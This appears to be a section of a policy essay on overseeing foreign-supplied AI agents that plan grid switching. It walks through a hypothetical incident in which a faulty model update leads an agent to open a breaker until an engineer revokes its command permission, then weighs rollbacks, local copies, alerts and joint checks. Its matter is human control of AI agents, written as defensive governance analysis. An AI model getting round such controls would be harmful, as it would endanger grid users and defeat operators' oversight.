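Suppose a company in country A supplies the model for an agent that plans overnight switching in country B. Nine grid operators in other countries use the same model. In each case, the agent may carry out any plan that passes a check by a conventional power-flow program.

1. At 02:00, the company updates the model. The new version misreads some maintenance records and treats lines that are out of service as available.
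2. By 02:20, the power-flow program in country B has blocked three plans.
3. At 02:25, a fourth plan gets through because its maintenance list is also out of date. The agent opens a breaker, and a town of 80,000 people now depends on a single line.
4. At 02:30, an engineer notices the blocked plans and removes the agent's permission to send commands.
5. At 02:40, staff close the breaker again, after checking that nobody is working on the line.

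The engineer prevented a blackout without help from any foreign authority. The operator still has to find out what went wrong, warn the nine others and manage the morning peak without its agent.

Local law is of little use overnight, because the provider's representative is asleep and couldn't restore the old model anyway. The law would have been more useful months earlier if it had required the provider to announce updates and keep the previous version available. It will also help the regulator obtain documents in the following weeks.

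If countries A and B have agreed to share oversight, country B's regulator can call a duty officer in country A, who tells the company to restore the old version and preserve the new one. This could take an hour or two. But the duty officer might refuse if the update also fixed a security flaw that criminals were exploiting in country A, because restoring the old version would protect country B's grid while exposing companies in country A to the flaw again.

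A supplier overseer modelled on DORA cannot order an immediate repair, but its register shows which other operators use the model. The overseer may later recommend that the provider test updates on a few customers first.

With local hosting, the agent would still have been using the old version at 02:00, and nothing would have happened. The operator might have found the fault in a test the next week. But if its engineers had installed the update without testing it, the only difference would have been that they had to repair it themselves.

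A shared alert could do the most for the other nine operators. Suppose each operator has a 1% chance of a blackout for every hour it follows the agent's unsafe plans, and the other nine don't notice the problem themselves. Country B's operator is exposed for half an hour. If the others receive a warning at 03:00, the ten operators' combined exposure is 9.5 hours, and the expected number of blackouts is about 0.1. If the warning arrives at 09:00, when government offices open, the combined exposure is 63.5 hours and the expected number is about 0.6.

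International law won't help that night, but it might later support country B's complaint if country A's government knew about the fault and let the company hide it.

Baldoni suggests that governments could also save time by authorising companies that host agents, in advance, to take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control. These companies may be able to restrict or stop an agent directly. In this case, the company might notice at 02:20 that its customers' safety checks were blocking far more plans than usual. It could then restore the old version everywhere without waiting for ten regulators.

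That is a good idea for a rollback but risky for a shutdown, because the provider doesn't know which control rooms have enough staff to work without the agent. Each operator should tell the provider in advance what to do in an emergency, such as letting the agent advise but not act. Governments would also have to agree on the list of permitted measures, or the provider could break one country's rule by obeying another's.

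### Small states, large states and shared grids

A small state has little power over a foreign AI company. If it passed its own version of the AI Act, a provider might leave the market rather than appoint a representative for one customer. But the state can regulate its own grid operator, and should do so first. The operator's licence could require notice of updates, a tested fallback, complete local logs and the ability to block every command from abroad.

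For an agent that has become hard to do without, the state should also require a copy that the operator controls, either in its own country or in a data embassy. The copy can be a simpler model that does only the essential work. If two sites and their maintenance engineers cost €2 million a year, 700,000 electricity customers would each pay just under €3 a year. If the agent saves less than this, the operator may be better off relying on its staff.

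The small state should then work with other states on everything that requires bargaining power. EU members already do this through the AI Act and could do it through an energy version of DORA. A small state outside the EU could adopt a larger neighbour's list of approved agents and keep the right to remove one, much as countries accept foreign aircraft certificates but can still ground a plane. Alert networks also suit a small state well, because receiving a neighbour's warning takes almost no resources.

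A large state can also demand access to providers. It has enough customers to make them comply and enough money to hire its own experts, so it should combine laws that apply abroad with direct oversight of the main suppliers. It still needs local copies of its most important agents, because even a large state can't override an order from a provider's own government.

Large states are often host countries as well, which gives them obligations that few have accepted. The most useful promise they could make would be to warn foreign infrastructure operators before cutting them off. US export controls offer a precedent. In May 2019, days after restricting sales to the Chinese company Huawei, the Commerce Department issued a 90-day licence so that customers could maintain networks that already used Huawei's equipment. The department later extended the licence until August 2020. A similar rule for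 AI could keep existing infrastructure agents running for 90 days while blocking new customers. A government might refuse if it thought the model was dangerous, but it could at least allow uses case by case.

On a shared grid, one country's decisions can black out another, so national rules are not enough. On November 4, 2006, a German grid company switched off a line across a river to let a cruise ship pass underneath. It had rescheduled the operation to about three hours earlier, which left neighbouring grid companies too little time to check the new plan properly. Half an hour after the switch-off, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. An agent that reschedules maintenance throughout the night could make the same mistake much more often than people do.

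Countries on a shared grid should agree that an agent may not switch any line that affects a neighbour until the plan has passed a joint check. They also need a common way to pause agents, and alerts that reach control rooms within minutes. Safety would depend on the least careful country, so each country should be able to see which agents the others allow to act.

A political quarrel would not necessarily end this cooperation. For almost three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania stayed on a grid that Moscow controlled. A sudden break would have hurt both sides. The three countries left in February 2025, after years of preparation and about €1.6 billion of investment. An AI provider has much less to lose than a neighbouring grid because it can cut off a foreign customer without blacking out its own country. Governments should therefore not expect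 the same restraint from AI providers.

### Cost, duplicated rules and concentration

Expert staff would be one of the largest costs. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, only some of whom enforce the rules for models. The office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while large AI companies' European offices pay $241,000 to $422,000. If each of the 27 EU countries hired ten specialists to examine the same few models, they would need 270 people, who would duplicate much of each other's work. A shared team of 60 could probably do the work better. National regulators would still need engineers who understand the local grid, because a central team can't tell whether an agent suits a particular network.

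Having several overseers can also burden a provider without making anyone safer. A company that sells one model to banks, grid operators and telephone companies might have to explain the same update to a different authority for each sector. Financial regulators have begun to deal with this. In January 2026, European and British authorities signed an agreement on overseeing critical suppliers (EBA, *The European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding*, 2026). The agreement covers information sharing during incidents such as power cuts and cyberattacks (FCA, *UK and EU regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding to strengthen oversight*).

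The European authorities first had to confirm that Britain's confidentiality rules were as strong as their own. Energy regulators would have to make the same check of each other's rules, and should start before they need the data. They could then share one technical examination of a model but decide separately where it may be used. Separate decisions are worth keeping because the 737 MAX showed the value of having a second regulator make its own judgment.

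The concentration of providers is the hardest problem, because if most are in one or two countries, those governments can affect other countries' infrastructure regardless of local law. European financial supervisors named external dependencies as a key vulnerability in their autumn risk update, according to EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026). The European Central Bank advises financial companies to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions, as Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports.

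A second provider helps much less if it answers to the same government as the first. Suppose that, when an operator needs its agent, each provider has a 2% chance of being unavailable for its own reasons and a 1% chance that its government has cut off all foreign customers. With one provider, the operator has about a 3% chance of losing the agent. A second provider in the same country reduces this to about 1%, because one government order would stop both. A second provider in another country reduces it to about 0.1% if the two governments act independently. Allied governments might act together, however, and two providers' models can share the same faults.

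A tested local copy can serve as the second provider. Local hosting is therefore more valuable to a country choosing between two companies in the same foreign city than to one with several independent suppliers. It also gives regulators more freedom, because they can suspend a dangerous model much more confidently if the operators using it have something else to switch to.
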